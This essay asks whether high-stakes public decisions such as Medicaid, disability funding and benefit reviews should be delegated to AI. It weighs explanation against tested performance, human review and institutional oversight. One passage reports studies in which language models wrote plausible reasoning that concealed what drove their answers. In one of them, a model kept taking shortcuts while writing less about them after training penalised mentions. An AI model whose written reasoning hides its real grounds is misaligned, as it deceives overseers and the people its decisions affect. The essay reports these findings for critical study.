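# Should high-stakes decisions be delegated to AI, and can trust in them rest on something other than explanation?

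## What is being decided, and what trust could rest on

Public agencies, hospitals, banks, employers and armed forces use computer systems to make or shape decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, a loan or treatment, and who stays in custody. Some of these systems apply rules that officials wrote down. Others use artificial intelligence (AI) in the narrower sense of models that learn patterns from past cases. Many people distrust both, and a common remedy is to require explanations of the systems' decisions. Critics of that remedy would instead rely on test results, a human official, auditors and courts, or a rule that keeps machines out of certain decisions.

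### A refusal in Michigan

Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, has a rare inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medications a day. In August 2025, after losing her private insurance, she applied for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The state refused her in September. According to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, the state health department relied on incorrect income information and wrote that she was not disabled. Noon did qualify, through Freedom to Work, a Medicaid programme for disabled people who have jobs. For some disabled applicants, Medicaid should count only half of their earnings. Her attorney, Anastassia Kolosova, believes that Bridges, the state's eligibility software, used the wrong income formula because it failed to identify Noon as disabled,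 although the state already had the evidence. When Noon called, state workers "didn't know anything about" Freedom to Work. She paid hundreds of dollars for her drugs, saw her doctor less often, and fought the refusal until the state approved her in January 2026.

The consulting firm Deloitte, which operates Bridges, says it found no anomalies that routinely deny Medicaid to disabled people, and the department says it knows of no widespread problem. KFF Health News does not describe Bridges as AI. The case is still a reasonable example of the problem, because a claimant refused by a machine-learning model would be in Noon's position, with a letter, a telephone number and a right of appeal.

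Noon would have received much the same letter if the refusal had been correct, so she can't tell a right refusal from a wrong one. What would justify her in accepting the refusal?

A high-stakes decision is one that seriously affects a person's health, liberty, income, legal status or safety and is hard to undo. Noon's case qualifies because the approval in January could not give her back the appointments she had gone without. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, as distinct from the department that made it and the firm that ran the software. These parties need different things. An engineer wants to find the fault and a caseworker wants to know when to overrule the screen, while Noon needs to know whether the refusal is right and how to get it changed if it is wrong. The refusal's contestability is her practical ability to challenge it and have it changed.

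Delegation means letting an AI system's output settle a case, either formally or because the person in charge almost always follows it. The risk depends partly on what the law asks the decider to do. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) compare two hypothetical laws in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate. The first gives a benefit to everyone whom a certain database lists as a citizen. A clerk or a program can look up the name, and the program will usually be quicker and at least as accurate. The second gives the benefit to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Someone has to judge how likely poverty is for each person, and that judgement can take into account circumstances nobody foresaw when writing the application form.

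Decisions that only require applying rules can also go wrong. If Kolosova is right, Noon's case depended on an entry and a formula, and required very little judgment. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined 71 American court dockets on disability, unemployment and food benefits, and found that outcomes departed from the law when there were errors in turning statutes into code.

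### Degrees of delegation

A system can take over more or less of a decision. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) argue that a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution are separate, and that permission for one does not extend to the next. Something similar applies to benefit claims.

At the lowest degree of delegation, the system gives advice. The US Social Security Administration plans to use AI to flag potential problems in the written reasoning behind disability decisions, according to *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* by the Technology Modernization Fund, which supports the project. An official may act on the flag or ignore it.

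At the next degree, the system recommends an outcome, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. This is usually called having a human in the loop. For example, a caseworker sees "refuse, income above limit" on the screen and has to confirm it before the letter goes out.

Above that, the system decides while a person monitors it and can step in, without approving each case: a human on the loop. How much this protects anyone depends on who is watching and how many cases pass by. The Bill that Brennan and colleagues criticised would let computer programs take decisions in Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. It would also let the agency's chief executive substitute a better decision for a wrong one. As introduced, the Bill barred the chief executive from passing that power to staff and imposed no duty to consider anyone's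 request. One office would have been the check on a national scheme. (Parliament had passed new NDIS laws by late August 2026, as the NDIS website confirms; the provisions described here are those of the Bill as introduced.)

At the highest degree of delegation, no person takes part in the decision. New Zealand's official standard for benefit decisions, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) describes how this works at a claimant's regular review. If she confirms that the ministry's information about her is correct, the system normally continues her payment at the current rate. If she misses the deadline, the system suspends it. If she reports a change, a member of staff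 looks at her case. In its public notice to claimants, *Modernising our processes*, Work and Income also promises that a person will conduct any review of an automated decision. This is a safeguard, but the review takes place after the decision, when payments may already have stopped.

### Formal and actual delegation

An agency can formally keep a person in the loop while software decides every case. In December 2025, Guardian Australia reported, based on an internal staff briefing, that a computer program would generate NDIS participants' funding and support plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. Two weeks later, NDIS's *a new way of planning* (2025) said that plans would "always be approved by real people". Both statements can be true if staff have to approve plans they cannot change, but those staff would then have nothing to decide.

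Brennan and colleagues say that under the planned model, an assessor who disagreed with a plan could only request a new assessment using different inputs. They report that Australia's aged-care service already works similarly, because assessors there must accept the outcome that the assessment tool generates. They rightly argue that a person's involvement in such arrangements reduces automation "only if the human has real power over the outcome".

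Delegation can also develop in practice without any rule requiring it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe how a machine's output can acquire authority from the organisation around it. A caseworker with forty files and a target to meet may be free to disagree with the system but rarely do so, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Brennan and colleagues quote a warning from the New South Wales Ombudsman that where a statute gives an official discretion and the official stops using it in practice, the system's outputs are unlawful.

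The wording of the New Zealand standard makes the gap between formal and actual human involvement matter more. Its requirements apply to automated decisions, which exclude any decision with substantial human involvement. An official who does real work on a case therefore exempts the decision from the standard's rules on testing and monitoring, which may be a reasonable trade. An official who only confirms what is on the screen should not exempt it, but the standard does not define "substantial", so much depends on how the ministry interprets the word. If the ministry counted routine confirmation as substantial, the claimant would lose the protection of those rules and get nothing in return.

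### Two kinds of explanation

An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, in terms a person can follow. It can take two different forms, depending on whether anyone can read the model itself.

An interpretable model is simple enough that its actual workings can be read directly. Imagine a home-care allowance that requires eight points:

| Assessor's finding | Points |
|---|---|
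| Cannot wash without help | 4 |
| Cannot cook a meal | 3 |
| Needs help during the night | 5 |

A claimant with seven points can see why the agency refused her. If the assessor missed that she needs help at night, she can see that her total should be twelve. Being able to read the rule doesn't make it fair, but it lets her see what to dispute, including the table itself. Disabled people often complain that narrow scoring tools cannot capture conditions that fluctuate, and CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) makes this complaint about New Zealand's reforms.

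Now suppose the agency replaces the table with a model trained on thousands of past claims. The model combines hundreds of entries in each file into a score between 0 and 1, and the agency refuses anyone below 0.5. Nobody can follow how the model computes the score, so a second program changes one entry at a time, reruns the model, and lists the entries that moved the score most. A claimant who scores 0.4 receives a list with two lines: living with another adult lowered her score by 0.3, and having had fewer than two hospital stays lowered it by 0.3.

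That list is a post hoc explanation, an account produced after the fact for a model whose workings cannot be read, and it may not match those workings. Suppose the model deducts 0.3 once, and only from people who fit both descriptions. Each line is then accurate on its own, since changing either entry would raise her score to 0.7. But a reader who adds the lines together will conclude that the two facts lowered her score by 0.6, double the real figure.

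An explanation can be accurate without justifying the decision. If Kolosova has correctly identified the fault, the Michigan letter accurately explained that Bridges refused Noon because it had her recorded as not disabled, which meant she earned too much to qualify. The refusal was still wrong, but the letter gave her something to dispute. Many people get less. Disability Rights Florida's *Self-Advocacy in AI-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes health-plan refusals where the stated reason is a short phrase or a code, and where a member who telephones may be told only that the system decided.

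### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Trust is an attitude, trustworthiness is deserving that attitude, and acceptance is going along with a decision, with or without trust. Discussions of "building trust in AI" often confuse the three, which makes it hard to tell whether an effort to build trust has worked.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes trust as a disposition to put questions about a system's reliability out of mind. But an explanation helps a doctor or official decide better only if they examine it critically, which means keeping those questions in mind. On this view, an employer who wants staff both to trust a tool and to scrutinise its explanations is asking for two incompatible attitudes.

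How far this argument applies depends on how trust is defined. If trust means confidence that has survived checking, a good explanation could support it. The conflict is also stronger for an official who uses the same tool all day than for a claimant, who reads one explanation of one decision and may not want to stop asking questions.

Examples from Michigan show that the three can occur separately. Noon told KFF Health News that she often "just wanted to give up". If she had, the department's files would have shown an uncontested refusal, which is acceptance without trust. A low rate of appeals is therefore weak evidence that people think a system is fair.

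A system can also become more trustworthy without people trusting it more. In 2024 mental health advocates warned the state that disabled people were ending up in Plan First, a limited programme covering family planning and sexual health. In January 2025 the state changed the software so that it must evaluate every other kind of coverage before approving anyone for Plan First. The department acknowledged the change only in April 2026, after reporters asked, and said that it had not been correcting system errors. For more than a year, claimants had no reason to think the software had improved, though it presumably had.

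A department could just as easily do the reverse, rewriting its refusal letters in a warm, clear style while leaving a faulty income formula unchanged. Trust and acceptance might well rise, but the same people would still go without their medicine.

### Five answers

Advocates of explanation hold that a claimant may accept a refusal when the agency can tell her why the system produced it, in terms she can follow and check. Those who think proven performance is enough say she may accept it when tests show that the system gets cases like hers right at least as often as the available alternative, whether or not anyone can explain how. Others want a person with real power over the outcome to make the decision or remake it at her request, and some would give her a legal or moral right to that. Supporters of institutional oversight would make agencies, auditors, courts and legislatures responsible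 for controlling the system as a whole and compensating people it harms, so that she does not have to police it herself. Those who favour restriction would keep AI out of certain decisions altogether.

The answers differ in how much they require before anyone uses a system. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reported in September that the algorithm Australia plans to use for disability funding had yet to be validated. Someone who relies on proven performance would have to reject it for now, however clear its explanations. The NDIS agency points out that the care sector has used the underlying assessment tool for over 20 years, but that record doesn't cover the new method for turning assessed needs into budgets.

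Explanation, performance testing, human decision-making and institutional oversight can all apply to the same system. The New Zealand standard combines parts of each. The ministry must assess accuracy before launch, tell each affected person how to appeal and who is accountable, give human reviewers the power to correct a decision, monitor results, and review compliance at least every three years. CCS Disability Action objects that the ministry can rewrite the standard without going to Parliament. The ministry replies, in effect, that the new law fixes what must be considered in the standard and widens the list of bodies the ministry has to consult.

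Combining the answers has drawbacks. If officials may override a tested model, the test results no longer apply to the decisions claimants receive, and someone has to test the official and the model together. Requiring interpretable models may rule out a more accurate one. And if *Attitudinal Tensions* is right about trust, it may be better for one person to rely on the tool and another to scrutinise it.

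Restricting automation rules out the other answers only for the decisions it covers, and a restriction can be narrow or temporary. CCS Disability Action wants no automation of disability-related entitlement decisions until New Zealand's Law Commission has finished a review and its safeguards are law. A restriction can also apply only to refusals. The country's ministry said in April 2025 that automation would renew an unemployment benefit but a staff member would make any decision not to renew it (RNZ, 2025). The ministry's 2026 plans kept staff in charge of reported changes but let the system suspend payments when a claimant does not reply in time. A claimant who never saw the letter would then stop receiving money, just as they would after a refusal.

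## Why explanation is demanded, and how far it delivers

Marie Noon could at least dispute the reason Michigan gave for refusing her Medicaid. Advocates of explanation want everyone who faces a high-stakes decision to have that chance. Some argue that institutions owe people reasons even when giving reasons doesn't change the results. Others argue that the results get worse when nobody can explain a system's output.

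### Reasons as something institutions owe

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh derives a right to explanation from informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her own interests to institutions that have power over her. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that self-advocacy includes planning as well as complaining. For example, if a disabled Michigan resident on Freedom to Work is offered ten more hours a week, she needs to know how Medicaid will count the extra pay before she accepts. If the state applies a published formula, she can work it out. If a model weighs hundreds of entries in a way nobody can follow, she has to take the hours to find out whether she will lose her insurance. If she does lose it, she needs to know the reason so that she can send the right evidence.

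These reasons for wanting an explanation apply even when the model is right. If two agencies make identical decisions but only one explains them, the other's claimants get the same money but can't tell what to change to get a different result, or answer the case against them. AI systems give some people power over others, and the political philosopher Seth Lazar argues that good results are not enough to make that power legitimate. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie similarly argue that a defendant should have the chance to speak at trial even if the court would reach the right verdict without hearing her, because this treats her as an equal whose account of her own life matters.

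Another version of the argument starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. Citizens disagree about religion and morality, so those who hold political power should justify its use with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. In 2021 Jocelyn Maclure argued that opaque AI fails this standard. If an official tells a citizen, "The model gave you 0.4, and we refuse anyone below 0.5," the statement is accurate, but the citizen cannot assess it as a reason.

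A critic can accept Rawls's principle and still reject Maclure's conclusion. Perhaps the agency only has to justify using the system, by publishing its purpose, error rates and test results, and need not explain each output. Buijsman agrees that such information is valuable, because it lets people object to the system as a whole. But a claimant may think the system acceptable in general and mistaken about her, and error rates don't help her argue that. This reply works well for benefits, where the claimant often knows facts the agency has missed. It is weaker for medical scans, since few patients could dispute a reading however well it was explained.

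### Accuracy in use

People who think explanation is unnecessary usually argue that outcomes are what matter and that accurate systems produce better ones. Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that outcomes are what matter, but denies that this favours opaque systems. In high-stakes settings a person normally makes the decision using the system's output, so the accuracy of the decisions can differ from that of the system.

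In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and earned more for each correct answer. Each participant answered, saw the output of an AI system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change the answer. People without the AI's help were right 55.5% of the time, and people with it 53.9%. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

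The opposite failure also occurs. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material, which suggests they had stopped checking.

These results show that a system's accuracy can be a poor guide to the decisions people make with it, but they don't show that explanation would solve this problem. The hotel-review result is somewhat awkward for Buijsman, because the simplest way to get 86% of the answers right would have been to leave the decisions to the system. Someone who cares only about outcomes could read it as a case for more delegation.

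Buijsman also argues that explanations help people challenge and correct mistakes. A claimant who thinks the agency used the wrong facts needs to see those facts. If she instead disputes what the agency inferred from them, she needs its reasoning, which a list of data or an accuracy figure can't replace. Engineers also need explanations to find the causes of errors. Anyone could guess from the shape and colour why Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but most errors are less obvious. A system whose mistakes people can find and fix should improve over time, and a test before launch can't measure that advantage. Buijsman concedes, though, that knowing the cause may not be enough, since developers often have few ways to change a model's behaviour other than retraining it.

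The resulting requirement is more modest than the paper's title suggests. If an opaque system still gives better results despite these difficulties, Buijsman says, the outcome argument no longer counts against it. An institution must be able to explain its decision, and it can sometimes do that even when it has used an opaque model. For example, a model might search a 300-page medical file and point an official to a consultant's letter. The official reads the letter, decides, and gives the letter as the reason. Buijsman would avoid an arrangement in which the model instead outputs "refuse" for the official to confirm, which leaves the official with no reason to give except that output.

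### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks institutions should stop trying to explain black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell whether her case is among them.

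Rudin disputed the usual defence of black boxes, which is that readable models are less accurate. She called this a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful entries, such as age, income or number of hospital stays. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can quickly read those rules and object to them, for instance because they count his sex against him.

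She argues on theoretical grounds that for many datasets, a large number of different models predict almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. Such a model isn't guaranteed to exist, and finding one takes work.

Later research has mostly supported her doubts about a general trade-off. Buijsman cites four studies, published between 2020 and 2022, that found no clear tendency for accuracy to fall as measured explainability rose. But deep learning, which passes data through many layers of learned calculations, is far ahead of readable models on images and free text. A table of points could not check officials' written reasoning, which the US Social Security Administration's planned tool is meant to do. The trade-off therefore depends on the task. For a benefit formula that uses a few dozen facts about a household, an agency should expect to find a readable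 model about as accurate as an opaque one.

Rudin made two proposals under which this could be settled case by case. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. The milder proposal would take little effort and would rightly put the burden of proof on the institution that wants to use a system nobody can interpret.

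### Reasoning that a language model writes

Language models can write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer, but this may only partly solve the problem. A claimant could read the reasoning as she would read an official's notes, but it is itself output. It can influence the answer that follows, but other parts of the computation can also determine the answer without appearing in the text.

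Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

Training can widen the gap between the reasons a model gives and what drives its decisions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less often but went on taking many of them. Similarly, an agency that trained a model to give acceptable reasons could get better refusal letters without changing what drives the refusals.

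Written reasoning can still be useful to a claimant. If it cites a rule and a fact, she can check both and judge whether they justify the decision, whatever actually caused the output. A court does much the same when it reviews an official's written grounds without knowing what the official was thinking. But she can't rely on the written reasoning to find out whether the model penalised her address or her accent, because the text may leave that out.

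### What EU law requires

European law already gives some people a right to an explanation. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and an Austrian court found that the firm had not provided it. The customer had to go to court again to enforce that ruling, and the second court asked the EU's highest court what exactly the firm had to do.

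The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires the firm to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny customers access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

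The "actually applied" standard would be hard for many post hoc explanations to meet. Yet the Court's suggestion about different data describes a fairly safe post hoc method, usually called a counterfactual explanation. The agency in the home-care example can rerun its model and truthfully tell the claimant that she would have scored 0.7, and qualified, if she had lived alone. But that doesn't give her any reason why living with another adult should count against her.

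Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further in one respect. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, so the right should still apply when an official signs the decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This comes close to Buijsman's position, since the duty is to explain the decision and the AI's part in it, and the wording does not mention the model's internal workings.

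The date from which people can use this right is less certain. The EU AI Act originally set it as 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since moved the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawyers could argue about which date governs Article 86, because the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for those high-risk systems have yet to start.

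### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most experiments on explanation show it to the person making the decision. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 such studies from 27 articles (XAI means explainable AI). Participants sorted cases into categories, such as genuine or fake reviews. Some worked without help, some saw only an AI system's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation.

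Haag measured the gain as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The 95% intervals show the range of average effects that fit the data.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation, against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
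| Against AI alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Against AI alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

A difference of 0.52 means that the average person given a prediction with an explanation did better than roughly 70% of those without help. That gain is substantial, but it comes from the prediction and the explanation together. Only the comparison with people given the prediction alone isolates the effect of the explanation. In that comparison, the average person given an explanation did better than about 54% of the other group, and 50% would mean no gain.

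Even that figure may be too high, because in the comparison with AI help alone, studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. A study has a high risk of bias when its design or reporting could distort the result, for example when it is unclear how the researchers assigned people to groups. When Haag removed the four studies in the highest risk category, the estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero. The comparison with no support did not show this pattern, so the evidence that people do better with AI help seems stronger than the evidence that explanations add to it.

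Haag's data give limited support to the idea that an average near zero conceals large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Much of the variation in the comparison with AI alone came from five unusual results. Without them, the remaining results were fairly consistent, with a difference of about 0.10. The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. Explanations that list the factors behind an output produced a gain of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19). Counterfactual explanations, the kind the Court of Justice suggested, had an estimated effect of −0.02, with an interval (−0.26 to 0.21) too wide to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

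Nearly all of this evidence concerns post hoc explanations, so it hardly tests Rudin's proposal. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, did test it, by asking people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Only some participants could see how the model worked. Those who saw the workings of a simple two-factor model were better at predicting its estimates, but no more inclined to follow it when that would have helped. Participants who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had more information to take in. Readable models give people an understanding that post hoc methods often don't, but in this experiment that understanding didn't make them better at supervising the model.

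### Explanations and misplaced trust

Even if explanations hardly improve decisions, they might still make people trust AI more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between trust and explainability, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (Elsewhere they give 0.194, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210.) They call the link "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the thresholds they cite. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the differences in trust.

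Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used an app that calculated their carbon footprints and gave a breakdown of how it reached each figure. The residents appreciated the breakdown, but they trusted the app mainly because researchers had made it and no company stood to profit.

A weak link between explanation and trust would not undermine Rudin's position. Atf and Lewis quote her and her colleagues as saying that interpretable models "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". On that view, a good explanation of a bad system should lower trust. The evidence on whether explanations have this effect is discouraging.

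Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants and found that explanations often strengthened people's trust in the system when its advice was wrong. They did not calculate a combined effect, so this conclusion rests on their reading of varied results. In one study, 41 participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions with explanations in several formats, none of which helped much in spotting incorrect recommendations. Another study, with 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, found very simple explanations especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Complex explanations were also a problem because they took more effort to process.

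In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and suitability scores from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of the factors behind each score. For the wrong scores, the researchers designed the chart to reveal the error. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English lowering his score, although his CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English.

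Participants who saw the charts said they understood the algorithm better, but they stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants who saw no charts. The charts made no clear difference when the scores were accurate. The researchers had predicted that explanations would expose the errors. They found the opposite in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs repeating, but it fits what Romeo and Conti report. The mere presence of an explanation seems to have reassured people who never compared it with the CV.

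Some designs do better. Buijsman cites an experiment by Spatola in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received answers without explanations relied on it more, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse. In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Buijsman discusses, as do Romeo and Conti, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced misplaced reliance when they made a hard answer easier to check. In another study in Romeo and Conti's review, Buçinca and colleagues had some participants decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, or slowed them down in other ways. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received simple explanations, but liked the system less.

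That last result should worry anyone who chooses a system by asking its users what they prefer. It also suggests a practical test for an explanation, which is whether it lets people check the output quickly instead of accepting it on faith. By that test, a note that a claimant's income exceeds the limit because of a payment on 3 March is more useful than a heat map over an X-ray. An official can look for the payment in the bank statement, but a doctor who is shown where the model found something still has to read the X-ray.

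### Helping people decide and helping them contest

Defenders of explanation have two replies to this evidence. Buijsman notes that in many of the disappointing studies, participants given explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do. If so, the explanations failed to make the system understandable, and we can learn little from these studies about how much real understanding would help. This is a fair point, although the apartment experiment suggests that people can understand a model and still miss its errors. But the methods in those studies are the ones agencies and hospitals can use now, and defending some better method does not justify relying on them.

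The other reply is stronger. Nearly all these experiments test whether an explanation helps a user decide, but the procedural argument was mainly about the person the decision is about. An official with forty files to get through may know nothing about the claimant beyond what is on the screen. The claimant has only one decision to think about, a strong motive to find any mistake, and direct knowledge of her own life. If she reads in the decision letter that she can wash without help, she knows at once whether that is true. Likewise, if a recruiter fails to compare a bar chart with a CV, the rejected applicant might still notice that the chart was wrong about his English.

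Experiments that involve decision subjects have mostly asked how fair or acceptable people find a decision. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers would need a set of decisions whose correctness they already knew. They would explain only some of them and compare how many wrongly refused people appealed, how many of those won, and how many correctly refused people appealed in vain. A good explanation should raise the first two numbers and lower the third. An explanation that merely reassured people would lower all three, and an agency that looked only at its appeal rate would mistake the drop in appeals for success.

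The benefit would also depend on what kind of mistake is common. When an agency has the wrong income on file, a list of the data it used is enough to reveal the error, without any explanation of the model. Counterfactual explanations help when a single fact made the difference. If the rule itself is wrong, as in the American benefits cases where officials mistranslated statutes into code, the claimant needs to see the rule and probably also needs help from someone who knows the statute.

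## The view that proven performance is enough

Those who think proven performance is enough would rather have a system that makes fewer mistakes, even if nobody can explain it, than rely on appeals to correct them. A claimant who wins an appeal still goes without money while she waits, and many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The best-known version of the argument comes from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add paracetamol to the list. Doctors rely on these drugs because experience and trials have shown they help.

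A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers understand nearly all the causes involved. London thinks doctors rarely understand the causes that well, and that a plausible theory can do harm when it replaces testing. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

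Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI in health care. They doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. Instead, they want developers to validate each system by testing it in as many different populations as possible and showing that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't bear a disproportionate share of the harm. Explanations can still help auditors find a system's flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi.

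Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two opposing views. On the Validation View, a doctor may use an opaque system's output if the system has passed the tests that drugs and medical devices have to pass. On the Explanation View, she may use it only if she also has an explanation of that output.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the objection that a machine-learning model may do much worse even at another hospital in the same city, because the data there differ from its training data. But this is a reason to test the model more, and an explanation would not make up for missing tests.

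The comparison is even weaker outside medicine. A doctor can be excused for not knowing how lithium acts on the brain, but an official who decides benefit claims can't be excused for not knowing why a claimant qualifies, because the legislature chose the conditions and wrote them down. London's argument therefore suits decisions that depend on a prediction, such as how likely a claimant is to fall into poverty, better than decisions that only require applying a rule.

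### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the argument into a theory of when someone may believe an AI system's output. They call it computational reliabilism. On their account, hospital staff are justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose calculated by an AI system is right if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

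The theory recognises four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model. They can look at how often similar systems have succeeded and failed, and ask experts in the field to judge the process.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that post hoc explanations cannot justify trust in an algorithm. If a second program produces a heat map of what influenced the first program's output, the doctor needs some reason to believe the heat map. Unless she can follow how the second program works, she has the same problem with it as with the first. This is a good argument against treating post hoc explanations as sufficient, but it doesn't apply to Cynthia Rudin's proposal to use models that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma are also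 inconsistent about transparency. They say that their theory doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

A harder problem is deciding whose cases to count when measuring reliability. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies reliabilism to forensic evidence, says the theory tolerates occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. But a system might be right about 96% of all claims and only 70% of claims from people with a particular claimant's condition. The second figure is more relevant to her case. She could narrow the group further by age, region and type of work until she was the only person in it and there was no track record to consult. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and reliabilists have no agreed answer.

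Some philosophers doubt that reliability can justify trust at all. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* reports their argument that we rely on a bridge but trust a colleague, because only the colleague has made a commitment she could break. The paper also reports a reply by Ferrario and colleagues, who define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. By that definition, a good test record can justify a doctor's trust, provided somebody else keeps monitoring.

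### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that people demand more transparency from machines than they have ever demanded from each other. They cite a British parliamentary committee, which said in 2018 that AI with a substantial impact on someone's life should not be deployed unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. In fields such as law, medicine and finance, the committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if those systems were less accurate.

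Few loan officers could meet that standard. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-dressed young applicant than to an unshaven one. The checker won't mention the applicant's appearance in the file, and may sincerely believe that income decided the matter. People often construct their reasons after the event, and critics object to post hoc explanations of AI decisions on the same ground.

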